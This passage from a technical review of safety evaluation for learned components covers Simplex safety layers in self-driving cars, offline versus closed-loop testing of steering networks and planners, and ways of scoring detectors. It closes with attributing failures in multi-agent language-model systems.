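| Perception Simplex | 0 | f₁ | 0.2 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.4 |

The original guarantee still holds because it covers only faults in obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, and they compare assuming correct lanes to the usual assumption that the brakes work. The comparison is weak because engineers can inspect and test brakes far more thoroughly than a learned lane detector. In the new design, a misplaced lane line can also make the safety layer ignore an obstacle it would previously have braked for, so the lane detector has become critical to avoiding obstacles.

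The independence condition also does not rule out failures with a shared cause. In the experiments, both learned outputs came from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end driving model. Neither output feeds into the other, but glare or a fault early in the network could corrupt both. A team that adopts this design would need to measure how often the two outputs fail together.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the learned layer ignore an obstacle and ran each design ten times per scenario. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unguarded car hit it every time, and both guarded designs always stopped. With the obstacle close by in the next lane, no design caused a collision, but Perception Simplex finished the route in one run out of ten, while the version that used lane information finished in seven. In a separate simulator, sending the reason back to the planner let the car finish 29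 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. These tests show that the version with lane information is less disruptive. The safety guarantee comes from the proof, and the tests add only weak evidence about safety because they were run in clear weather without traffic.

Every design of this kind shifts the burden of evidence to the safety layer, so the geometric detector, the software that chooses between the two layers, the brakes and the lidar all become critical. Combining two sources of commands can be difficult, as Uber found with the Volvo's factory brake, and a monitor that brakes too readily can cause rear-end crashes. The lidar deserves particular attention in the tested design because the learned driving model also uses lidar data. A dirty or misaligned sensor could therefore hide an obstacle from both layers, which the proof assumes never happens.

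## Experiments comparing component test scores with whole-system behaviour

Teams can rarely prove that a learned component will never make the whole system unsafe, so they usually score the component on stored data and assume that a better score means a safer system. Researchers can check this assumption by scoring a component offline, running it in a closed loop, and comparing the results.

### Three steering networks on 90 simulated roads

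Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran an early controlled comparison in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They used three public networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which compute a steering angle from forward-facing camera images. In a driving simulator, they generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of values of 32 settings, such as weather, road shape and speed.

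In the offline test, the simulator supplied images from a car that followed the road correctly, and a network passed if the average size of its steering errors was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Verdicts that disagreed |
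|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

In all but two of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the offline test but failed the whole-system test. In the other two, both results were close to the pass marks, and the car stayed in its lane only because the road was short. The rank correlation between average steering error and distance from the lane's centre was positive but below 0.5 for every network.

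An offline failure was informative, since 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed offline also failed in the closed loop. Passing offline was a poor guide to closed-loop behaviour, because 150 of the 194 scenarios that passed (77%) then failed in the closed loop. But these networks steered badly and failed the closed-loop test in about 83% of all scenarios. Always predicting failure would therefore have matched the closed-loop result about 83% of the time, compared with 44% for the offline test. The disagreement rate might be quite different with better networks.

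The percentages also depend on the pass marks. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees because they calculated that an error of that size would take a car one metre off line in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. They report that halving this limit changes the counts but not the conclusion, and the weak correlations do not depend on any pass mark.

### How errors below one degree became a lane departure

In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If the front wheels point slightly the wrong way by a constant angle δ (in radians), the car's path bends, and its sideways drift after t seconds is approximately

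drift = v²t²δ / (2L)

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and rear axles. For a car with L = 2.7 metres travelling at 30 km/h, an error of half a degree produces a drift of 0.8 metres after 2.7 seconds and 1.5 metres after 3.7 seconds.

This happens only when the errors are mostly in the same direction. A network that steers 2 degrees too far left and then 2 degrees too far right may stay in its lane, although its average error is four times as large. The offline score ignores the direction of each error, so it doesn't measure this difference between the two networks.

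The car's drift also changes the network's input images. In the offline test, every image comes from a car in the right place, but in the closed loop the network has to recover from positions near the edge of the lane. The error-injection experiments found that later stages of a driving system can compensate for many missed detections, but here the network controlled the steering directly, with no later stage to correct its errors.

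### The search for conditions in which offline tests suffice

Offline tests would still save a lot of time if engineers knew when to trust them. Ul Haq and colleagues used one algorithm to find the scenario settings most closely linked to agreement between offline and online tests, and another to turn those settings into if-then rules. They then ran more scenarios until they knew each rule's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. The study took over 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

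No rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right more than 71% of the time. The best one applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with a pavement, and it had seemed 90% accurate before the extra runs. The most accurate rule overall was that the two tests of Autumn would disagree on curved roads, which they did 95% of the time.

The rules differed because the networks had different weaknesses. Chauffeur was so poor on curves that it tended to fail both tests there, which counts as agreement. Komanda's rule depended on rain and buildings, probably because Komanda uses the whole image while the other two networks crop it. A rule learned from one network is therefore of little help in predicting agreement for another. Even a good rule would have limited value, because a tester wants to know when an offline pass means a closed-loop pass, and "agreement" also includes cases where both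 tests fail.

Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline tests to be enough when the network's output does not affect its next input, for example when it only warns a driver. They also describe a 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues that found a similarly weak link between offline and closed-loop results. The link was stronger when the testers added images from side-facing cameras and chose a better error measure. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later replication of the steering study, with improved methods, found a closer relationship between the two kinds of result. The 2021 percentages are better read as a warning against relying on offline passes than as a general disagreement rate.

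### Open-loop and closed-loop scores for planners

Planning researchers call offline tests "open-loop". The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. This score penalises safe alternatives, such as waiting behind a parked van that the human overtook. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one reason why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Other reasons are that open-loop tests use situations created by an expert driver and leave out other road users' reactions.

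In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners that had been through both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Of seven planners, UniAD had the lowest displacement error but the second-worst driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had a higher error and the best driving score. A useful error measure would have a rank correlation near −1 with the driving score. They report −0.36, though their published figures seem to give only −0.14. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but displacement error is a poor basis for choosing between designs. They also cite a small network that matched the best open-loop results of its time using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

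A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, instead asks whether the planned path would be safe. It moves a simulated car along a four-second plan and calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC falls to zero or a half if the car causes a collision. DAC falls to zero if the car leaves the drivable area, and the whole plan then scores zero, however smooth it is. TTC is based on the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

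Across eight planners, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score and ordered 25 of the 28 pairs of planners the same way. This is a big improvement on displacement error. With only eight planners, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

The clearest exception was SafeDrive. It had the best NAVSIM results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but ranked fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit their description of the scoring very well, because their main comparison uses a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

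The driving score is also an odd measure of safety. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The version that penalises slow driving also multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car is too slow. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 50, while one that finishes without hitting anyone but is too slow twice scores 49.

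One of the study's main findings is that progress predicts the driving score (0.83) better than collision avoidance does (0.45). Open-loop collision scores may still predict collisions, but a team interested in safety would need to compare them with closed-loop collisions to find out.

Open-loop scores may be more reliable for comparing successive versions of one design than for comparing different designs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of networks but were related differently in other families.

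### Approximating closed-loop tests from recorded data

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, developed a compromise that became NAVSIM v2. It tests whether a planner can recover from small deviations without running a full interactive simulation:

1. The planner receives recorded images and produces a four-second plan. A simple simulation moves the car along the plan, lets other vehicles react, and scores the result.
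2. The planner then receives artificial images from positions around the place where the human driver was after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side. The researchers generate these images in advance from the original recording.
3. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each position, and the simulation scores it in the same way.
4. The benchmark averages these second scores, giving most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first score.

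Computing the combined score takes about 13 planner runs per scenario, compared with 80 in a conventional eight-second simulation. Across 83 planners, the combined score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best single-stage score.

The improvement is useful but modest. The closed-loop simulator gave every planner the true positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, so the correlation tests the scoring of paths but not the artificial images. Cao and colleagues also do not claim that the scores predict driving on real roads.

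They checked the images separately, using one camera-based planner trained only on real data:

| Images | Perception score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, original position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Artificial, original position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Artificial, shifted positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Replacing real images with artificial ones cut the perception score by almost a fifth but hardly affected the planned paths. Moving the car cut the planning score by more than a quarter, with little change in the perception score. A developer who relied only on the perception score would have misjudged which change harmed planning.

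Other benchmarks combine recorded and simulated data differently. *DriveE2E* (2025) shows the tested car simulated images that change as it moves, but replays the surrounding traffic from recorded logs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, classes the original NAVSIM as an open-loop test even though its scores come from simulation.

| Test | What the planner sees | How other vehicles move |
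|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Recorded images, once | Repeat the recording |
| NAVSIM v2 | Recorded images, then artificial ones from nearby positions | React by a simple rule |
| DriveE2E | Simulated images that follow the car's movements | Repeat the recording |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated images that follow the car's movements | React to the car |

Anyone using a planner's score as safety evidence therefore needs to know which test produced it. For example, if the car cuts off another driver, none of the first three tests would show whether that driver brakes sharply and causes a new hazard further along the route.

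### Weighting detection errors by distance and by effect on the plan

The standard score for an object detector is average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are real. Missing a car 60 metres away lowers the score as much as missing one just ahead. Researchers have tried to fix this by giving nearby objects more weight. Another approach is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure the distance between the two planned paths.

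Schreier and colleagues tested which scores predict driving. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. Each detector drove 36 simulated routes with the same tracker and planner. The table shows the strength of the correlation between each offline score and the driving results, ignoring the sign:

| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
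|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average gap between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Gap at the end of planned paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The nuScenes score combines a version of average precision with errors in each object's position, size, orientation and speed. Weighting average precision by distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. The collision result is more relevant to a safety study.

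The scores based on the planner did worse, which is surprising because they were meant to follow the system's behaviour most closely. They may have done worse because they average over every moment of a drive, so a one-metre shift in the planned path counts as much on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist. Schreier and colleagues tested only two such scores with one planner, so other versions might do better.

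These correlations are much higher than those for the steering networks, probably in part because of the method. Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores from data recorded during each detector's own closed-loop drives, so the data included situations that the detector's errors had created. A fixed set of stored images would not include those situations. Including half-trained detectors also widened the range of quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The scores are therefore likely to be less useful for choosing between two good detectors.

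Still, the saving is large. Offline scoring took about four minutes per detector, and the simulated drives took three days.

A detector can also find an object too late. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore includes detection time in its safety score. In four sets of results from virtual scenarios, the share of objects found was 0.50, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.35, and the corresponding safety scores were 0.47, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.58. The fourth set ranks below the first on objects found but above it on the safety score, which accounts for timing and relevance. These figures alone do not show which ranking better predicts collisions, and the paper states that a good score does not guarantee a safe system.

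### From a confusion matrix to the probability of stopping

A correlation can rank detectors, but it does not give the probability that a particular car will behave correctly. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) calculate this probability from the controller's rules and the detector's confusion matrix, a table of error rates like the one in the later TaxiNet study.

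In their example, a car approaches a place where a pedestrian may be waiting. It must stop just before that place if someone is there, and must not stop otherwise. The road consists of numbered cells, and at each time step the detector gives one label and the controller acts on it. The probability that the car moves from state s to state s′ is

P(s → s′) = Σ C(y, x)

where x is what is really there, C(y, x) is the probability that the detector labels it y, and the sum covers every label y that makes the controller choose that move. As with TaxiNet, these probabilities form a Markov chain, which gives the chance that the car meets the requirement.

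Suppose a pedestrian is waiting and the detector answers "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. The car is 55 cells away and moving at 10 cells per step. It can slow by only one cell per step, and 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, so it has to brake at every step. The controller slows down for both "pedestrian" and "object", but only "pedestrian" brings it to a complete stop. The car therefore needs one of those two labels nine times in a row and then "pedestrian":

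P(stop) = (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

(Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, apparently with a misplaced decimal point.) With the same detector, a car moving at one cell per step can stop in a single step, so it needs only the last label to be correct and stops with probability 0.67.

Changing the detector's errors shows which ones matter for the fast car:

| Probability of "pedestrian" | Probability of "object" | Probability of "empty" | Probability that the fast car stops |
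|---|---|---|---|
| 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 0.09 |
| 12/15 | 0 | 3/15 | 0.11 |
| 10/15 | 5/15 | 0 | 0.67 |

An accuracy score would rank the second detector first because it recognises 80% of pedestrians instead of 67%, but the higher rate hardly helps. The third recognises no more pedestrians than the first, yet the car stops seven times as often because the detector never reports an empty pavement.

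Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms. A detector that missed fewer pedestrians made the car stop for pedestrians more often, but also caused more stops when none were there. No setting was best for both requirements, so someone has to decide how much needless stopping is acceptable.

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, applies the method to PointPillars, a lidar detector, using the public nuScenes driving data. Of 23,500 labelled pedestrians within 40 metres, the detector recognised 63%, missed 34% and mistook 3% for other objects. Most of its errors were therefore missed pedestrians, the kind of error that caused the problem in the worked example.

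Counting every pedestrian separately may be too strict, because a car can stop for a crowd without detecting everyone in it. The chapter therefore also scores whether the detector reports at least one pedestrian in each 10-metre distance band. This gave a higher probability of meeting the stopping requirement, but it was too lenient because a lidar scans in every direction, so detecting someone behind the car could hide a failure to detect someone in front. Dividing each band into patches about as wide as a car gave a probability between the other two and is probably the most sensible of the three methods.

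The calculated probabilities were far below the levels that safety engineers usually want, such as 1 − 10⁻⁶. They came close to 1 only when the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it omits tracking. It also assumes that the surroundings stay still and that errors at successive steps are independent.

The same method can work backwards from a target for the car to a target for the detector. In one example, the chapter derives a lower limit for the chance of stopping of 1.58r − 0.622, where r is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises. If the car must stop with probability 0.89, then

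r ≥ (0.89 + 0.622) / 1.58 ≈ 0.96

This gives the detector's developers a requirement tied to the car's behaviour, but it applies only with that controller.

### Spot checks with the whole system

Each of these links between component scores and system behaviour is a model, and a few tests of the whole system can show that it is wrong. The calculation for the fast car gave a 0.09 probability of stopping, assuming that the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next. If the detector instead gives the same label throughout an approach, the car stops whenever that label is "pedestrian", and the probability of stopping is 0.67.

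Ten drives are enough to distinguish these two models, because the first predicts about one stop in ten drives and the second about seven. If the team rejects the first model whenever the car stops at least four times, it will reject it wrongly less than 1% of the time. If the second model is right, the team will miss the problem about 2% of the time. Ten drives can therefore refute the model that someone used to calculate a failure rate of one in a million, even though they are too few to establish that rate.

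Testers learn more from conditions in which the two models make different predictions, such as a fast approach or a pedestrian who comes into view late. With an excellent detector and a slow car, both models would predict a stop nearly every time, so ten successful stops would not favour either.

Testers should also rerun in closed loop some randomly chosen cases that the component passed offline. For each of the three steering networks, the chance that five such runs would all go well was less than 1 in 2,000, so even five runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

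A set of checks with no failures is weaker evidence. If 20 randomly chosen offline passes all succeed in the closed loop, up to 14% of all offline passes could still fail there, at 95% confidence. The team can learn more from each run by comparing measurements as well as outcomes. If the model predicts that the car will start braking 40 metres from a pedestrian and the car repeatedly starts at 30, something is wrong even if it always stops in time.

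Wang, Jiang and colleagues recommend recalibrating the link between open-loop and closed-loop scores as more planners are scored on both. They note that a planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, so a small mismatch may be noise and testers should repeat the run. A change of architecture is a good reason for new checks, because Waymo found that the relationship differs between families of networks. Some checks also need a real vehicle on a test track, because a simulator and a model built from its data can contain the same error.

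## End-to-end networks and language-model agents

Most of the methods described so far need components whose outputs someone can score or alter. Such components are hard to find in an end-to-end driving network, which maps camera images directly to a path. They are also hard to find in a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step and may call other models, tools and a memory in a different order on every task.

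### Correct detections that the path may not use

Many end-to-end driving networks still produce outputs like those of a modular driving system. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021) describes a network that uses lidar data and a map to detect objects, predict their movements and score each position the car could occupy. The planner samples physically possible paths and picks the one with the best score. A version trained without labelled objects performed worse, so these intermediate outputs can help with training as well as testing.

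Testers can score the detections and forecasts offline, but the scores support a claim about the path only if the path depends on those outputs. Let h be the network's internal features, a long list of numbers calculated from the sensor data. A common arrangement is

detections = g(h)

path = f(h, detections)

If f gives the detections no weight, the network can detect every pedestrian and still plan a path through one. It could also steer safely around pedestrians even if its detection output is poor, because h carries information about them directly to the path.

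Testers can investigate by deleting a pedestrian from the detections, editing the same pedestrian out of the images, and comparing the paths:

| Deleting the detection changes the path | Editing the images changes the path | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The path depends at least partly on the detection |
| No | Yes | The information reaches the path through h |
| No | No | The network ignores this pedestrian |
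| Yes | No | The deletion gave the planner an unnatural input |

Deleting the detection alone cannot distinguish the second row from the third, although the third is far more dangerous if the pedestrian is in the car's way.

### Removing intermediate outputs

*MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs of several modules in an existing end-to-end planner made planning only slightly worse, and suggests that the planner's design made poor use of those outputs. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) similarly notes that some modules in another planner, PARA-Drive, affected planning much more than others. A good score for a module that barely affects the planned path is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

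*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports an experiment that set each input to the planning stage to zero in turn. Without the inputs that guide the car towards its destination, the driving score fell from 95.30 to 20.64 in one case and 32.64 in another. Current speed was also important, while past speeds contributed little. Setting an input to zero is a crude test, however, because it can supply false information instead of removing information. A speed of zero, for example, means that the car is stationary.

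Averages can also hide individual scenes in which the planner relies on the wrong object. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, examined this in SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner. Guo and colleagues, who work for the car maker Geely, removed detected objects one at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. They compared this influence with a rough estimate of whether the object could physically matter:

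plausibility = detection confidence × max(overlap with the car's path, urgency) × class weight

Urgency rises as the time to a possible collision falls, and the class weight is higher for pedestrians. If an object has a large influence but low plausibility, the planner may have learned to respond to a coincidence, for example by slowing near a certain kind of building.

On average, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant objects. But in some frames, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one. Hiding the suspicious objects from the planner changed its standard open-loop error by less than 0.1 metres, so a developer watching only that error would have missed the problem.

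The plausibility formula can also underrate objects that matter but lie outside the car's path. A child standing still on the kerb scores close to zero on both overlap and urgency, and because the formula multiplies the scores, even a high class weight leaves the result near zero. A planner that slowed down for the child would therefore look as though it relied on an irrelevant object, and hiding the child would remove sensible caution. The method is good for finding frames that a person should inspect, but the formula should not be used alone to decide which reactions are mistakes.

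Guo and colleagues also warn about a circular test. If testers use the plausibility formula to choose which objects to delete, and the repair has already hidden those objects, the repaired planner gets a perfect stability score even if the formula is wrong.

### Driving models that describe the scene

Some newer planners contain a vision-language model, which produces text about the scene as well as a path. The text is another intermediate output and can be just as disconnected from the driving. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) slightly altered the written record of the car's recent movements that such models receive with the images. In one scene, the models' text still correctly identified a red light and the need to wait, but the planned paths moved sideways to match the altered record. Checking only the text would have missed this failure.

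Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, tried to make the connection explicit. Some of the team work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. They left an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged and added a separate check:

1. The planner proposes 32 paths and scores them.
2. A vision-language model writes a sheet of facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead.
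3. Fixed rules remove any path that contradicts the sheet, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light or passing within half a metre of a listed road user.
4. The car follows the planner's favourite among the remaining paths.

Every intervention now has a stated cause that an engineer can look up. It is less clear whether the facts improved the driving. On a difficult set of NAVSIM scenes, the check raised the score by 2.4 points out of 100. As a control, Jain and colleagues altered the paths in the same frames without using any facts. The check beat this control by 2.0 points, which could be chance. With exact facts taken from maps and human labels, the margin was 3.6 points and unlikely to be chance. The main limit is therefore probably the quality of the facts. The vision-language model missed about a third of red lights in real images.

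Jain and colleagues also gave the same facts to two learned components as ordinary inputs, and neither showed a detectable benefit, so a network given correct information may not use it.

The check does not guarantee safety, because the car follows the planner's original choice if all 32 paths break a rule. The vision-language model also ran offline, so the experiment does not show that it could keep up with a moving car. A check may also hurt a better planner. After Jain and colleagues improved path selection by other means, a limit based on the stated free distance raised the score by only 0.3 points on the difficult scenes and lowered it by 2.0 points on ordinary ones.

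### Whether developers should keep modules

Waymo described its own design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025. It trains one large model end to end, whose parts exchange learned features. The model also outputs explicit representations of objects, their attributes and road elements, which Waymo uses for simulation and for safety checks during driving. A separate layer in the car validates the planned paths.

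This is a sensible compromise, because the learned features can carry details that a list of objects leaves out, while testers can mark the explicit outputs right or wrong. But Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. If the validation layer was running, it presumably did not check for closures or lacked correct information about them. Having a validation layer is therefore weak evidence of safety until a developer shows which hazards it covers and how often it catches them.

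Zheng and colleagues argue for explicit interfaces in general, because safety requirements concern objects, distances and traffic rules, and nobody can check these against unlabelled internal features. They also want each interface to specify units, coordinates, how long information stays valid and how uncertain it is. If an interface in the car that crashed in Tempe had specified what happens to an object's history when its label changes, for example, someone might have tested that case.

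There are also good arguments for merging modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that modular cars rely heavily on hand-written planning rules, which often work poorly across the variety of real roads. Information can also be lost at each boundary between modules. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" does not record that the person is looking at a phone.

*SparseDrive* (2024) objects to correcting a planned path using detected objects, because this breaks the end-to-end design and seriously increases path error. The objection is weak on safety grounds, because path error also penalises safe departures from the human driver's route.

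Developers have good reason to merge modules for performance, but a safety argument still needs a few explicit outputs and a check that uses them. Like other safety layers, this check is most useful when it does not depend on the network's own detections.

### Possible components of a language-model agent

Consider an invented agent that handles refund requests for a shop. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order, consults notes from earlier conversations, and may send money. A team could divide it like this:

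| Component | What belongs inside the boundary | An error that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The model, its instructions and its sampling settings | It misreads the date of purchase |
| Orchestrator | The code or model that chooses the next step | It skips the order lookup |
| Tool | The order database and the code that formats its replies | It returns another customer's order |
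| Memory | The stored notes and the search that retrieves them | It supplies an outdated refund policy |
| Filter | The check on proposed actions and its threshold | It approves a payment to the wrong account |

The orchestrator should have its own row. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 agent logs in which poor coordination and design did as much harm as individual models' errors. The paper also notes that an agent can fail silently, because nothing halts the program when a model makes a bad decision.

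An agent can fit this table and still have no fixed fault tree. If any of the five components can act at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible orders. For a route r through the components, the probability of a hazard is

P(hazard) = Σ P(r) × P(hazard | r)

Changing one component can alter both factors. A new language model might look up orders more reliably but consult the memory less often, so old tests of the memory would no longer reflect how the agent uses it.

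How critical a language model is also depends on its permissions. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, observes that a response that is harmless as advice may have serious consequences when it directly triggers a payment. The same model is therefore much more critical in an agent that sends refunds than in one that drafts replies for a clerk, even though its test scores are the same.

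### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Researchers have tried to find the critical parts of such systems by studying failed runs. Zhang and colleagues defined this task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify the same agent and step by reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

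Newer methods do much better on the same 184 failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps in both directions. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows handoffs between agents backwards from the final answer, which shortens the log that the model has to examine. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to rank the steps in a log, instead of using a large language model.

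| Method | Failures tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with two smaller models | 1,140 long logs | about 52% | 22% to 24% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 300 injected errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
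| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 injected errors | – | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural failures | – | 27.1% |

Part of the improvement comes from better language models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, when just given the whole log, identifies the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 28%. This approach still fails on long logs. It finds the step in only 2 of the 58 Who&When failures from hand-built systems, whose logs average 52 steps. The long logs in the table average 156 steps. Luo and colleagues also withheld the correct answers to those tasks but supplied them for Who&When, so length may not explain the whole drop.

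The large gap in the table is between injected errors and natural ones. The injected errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures. Each was made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point, injecting an error, and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection includes only runs in which the error turned success into failure. The labels are reliable because the altered step is known.

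But the injected errors are also easier to find. The logs that Duan and colleagues used from this collection average about six steps, compared with 27 for the natural failures, so random guesses are right 31% of the time instead of 9%. The injection may also leave traces. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words and removed the task descriptions, their classifier still found 86.8% of the injected errors, so it apparently didn't need most of the text's meaning. On agent systems left out of its training, it found 49.0%, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4%). The 90.9% is therefore a poor guide to how well such a tool would work on a new agent.

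The filtering also creates a problem for ranking components, because it removes the injected errors that the agent recovered from. A team needs to count those errors to estimate how often an error in each component leads to failure. The replay method would work very well for this if testers kept every run.

### Experts who blame different steps

Low accuracy on natural failures is partly due to the labels, on which experts often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting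 with code.

Experts agree more when they have to choose one critical step on a well-defined task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators reached an agreement of 0.91 on tasks in which an agent helps a user and 0.67 on long programming tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that forcing a single choice hides failures that required several errors together.

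Which step gets blamed also depends on the definition of blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4 and a verifier approves it at step 6. Deng and colleagues blame the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, which is step 4. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame step 6, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. In a fault tree, both errors would feed an AND gate, so a team choosing components to test should record both.

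Better logs are an easier way to improve diagnosis than better definitions. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records, including the instructions and messages that each component received. Their method found the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed those inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% for components and 17% for steps. When they could also rerun the system from a suspicious step with a changed input, step accuracy rose to 33%.

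Even imperfect attribution can be useful for repairs. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a tool that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the tool's usual feedback. But nearly all these experiments study task failures, which are not the same as hazards. A refund agent could satisfy its customer and be counted as a success even though it exposed someone else's address. A team concerned with safety would have to define the hazardous actions first, then search for them in successful runs as well as failed ones.

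### Which of the four questions still have answers

| Question | End-to-end driving network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the boundaries? | Around the whole network, or at an intermediate output that demonstrably affects the path | Around tools, memory and filters, but often unclear between roles played by one model |
| Which components are critical? | Partly answerable, by altering outputs and images in chosen scenes | Partly answerable, by injecting errors and keeping every run |
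| What rule combines component results? | None for internal outputs, but a proven outer check can supply one for some hazards | None while routes vary freely, but a fixed gate on dangerous actions can supply one |
| What covers the untested remainder? | Closed-loop tests of the whole network, plus an independent check | Trials of the whole agent in a fixed configuration, plus limits on its permissions |

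The whole network is the only defensible component to study when altering its intermediate outputs does not change the planned path in an understandable way and nothing independently checks that path before the vehicle follows it. Scores for detections inside the network may still help developers find faults, but they cannot reduce the number of tests that the safety claim needs. To show that such a network fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, the team still needs about 3,000 failure-free closed-loop encounters.

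If an agent uses one language model as planner, worker and verifier, the same misunderstanding can affect all three roles, even though they have different names in the log. Testing each role separately therefore gives little evidence about whether the verifier will catch the worker's errors. The component to study is then the model together with its instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

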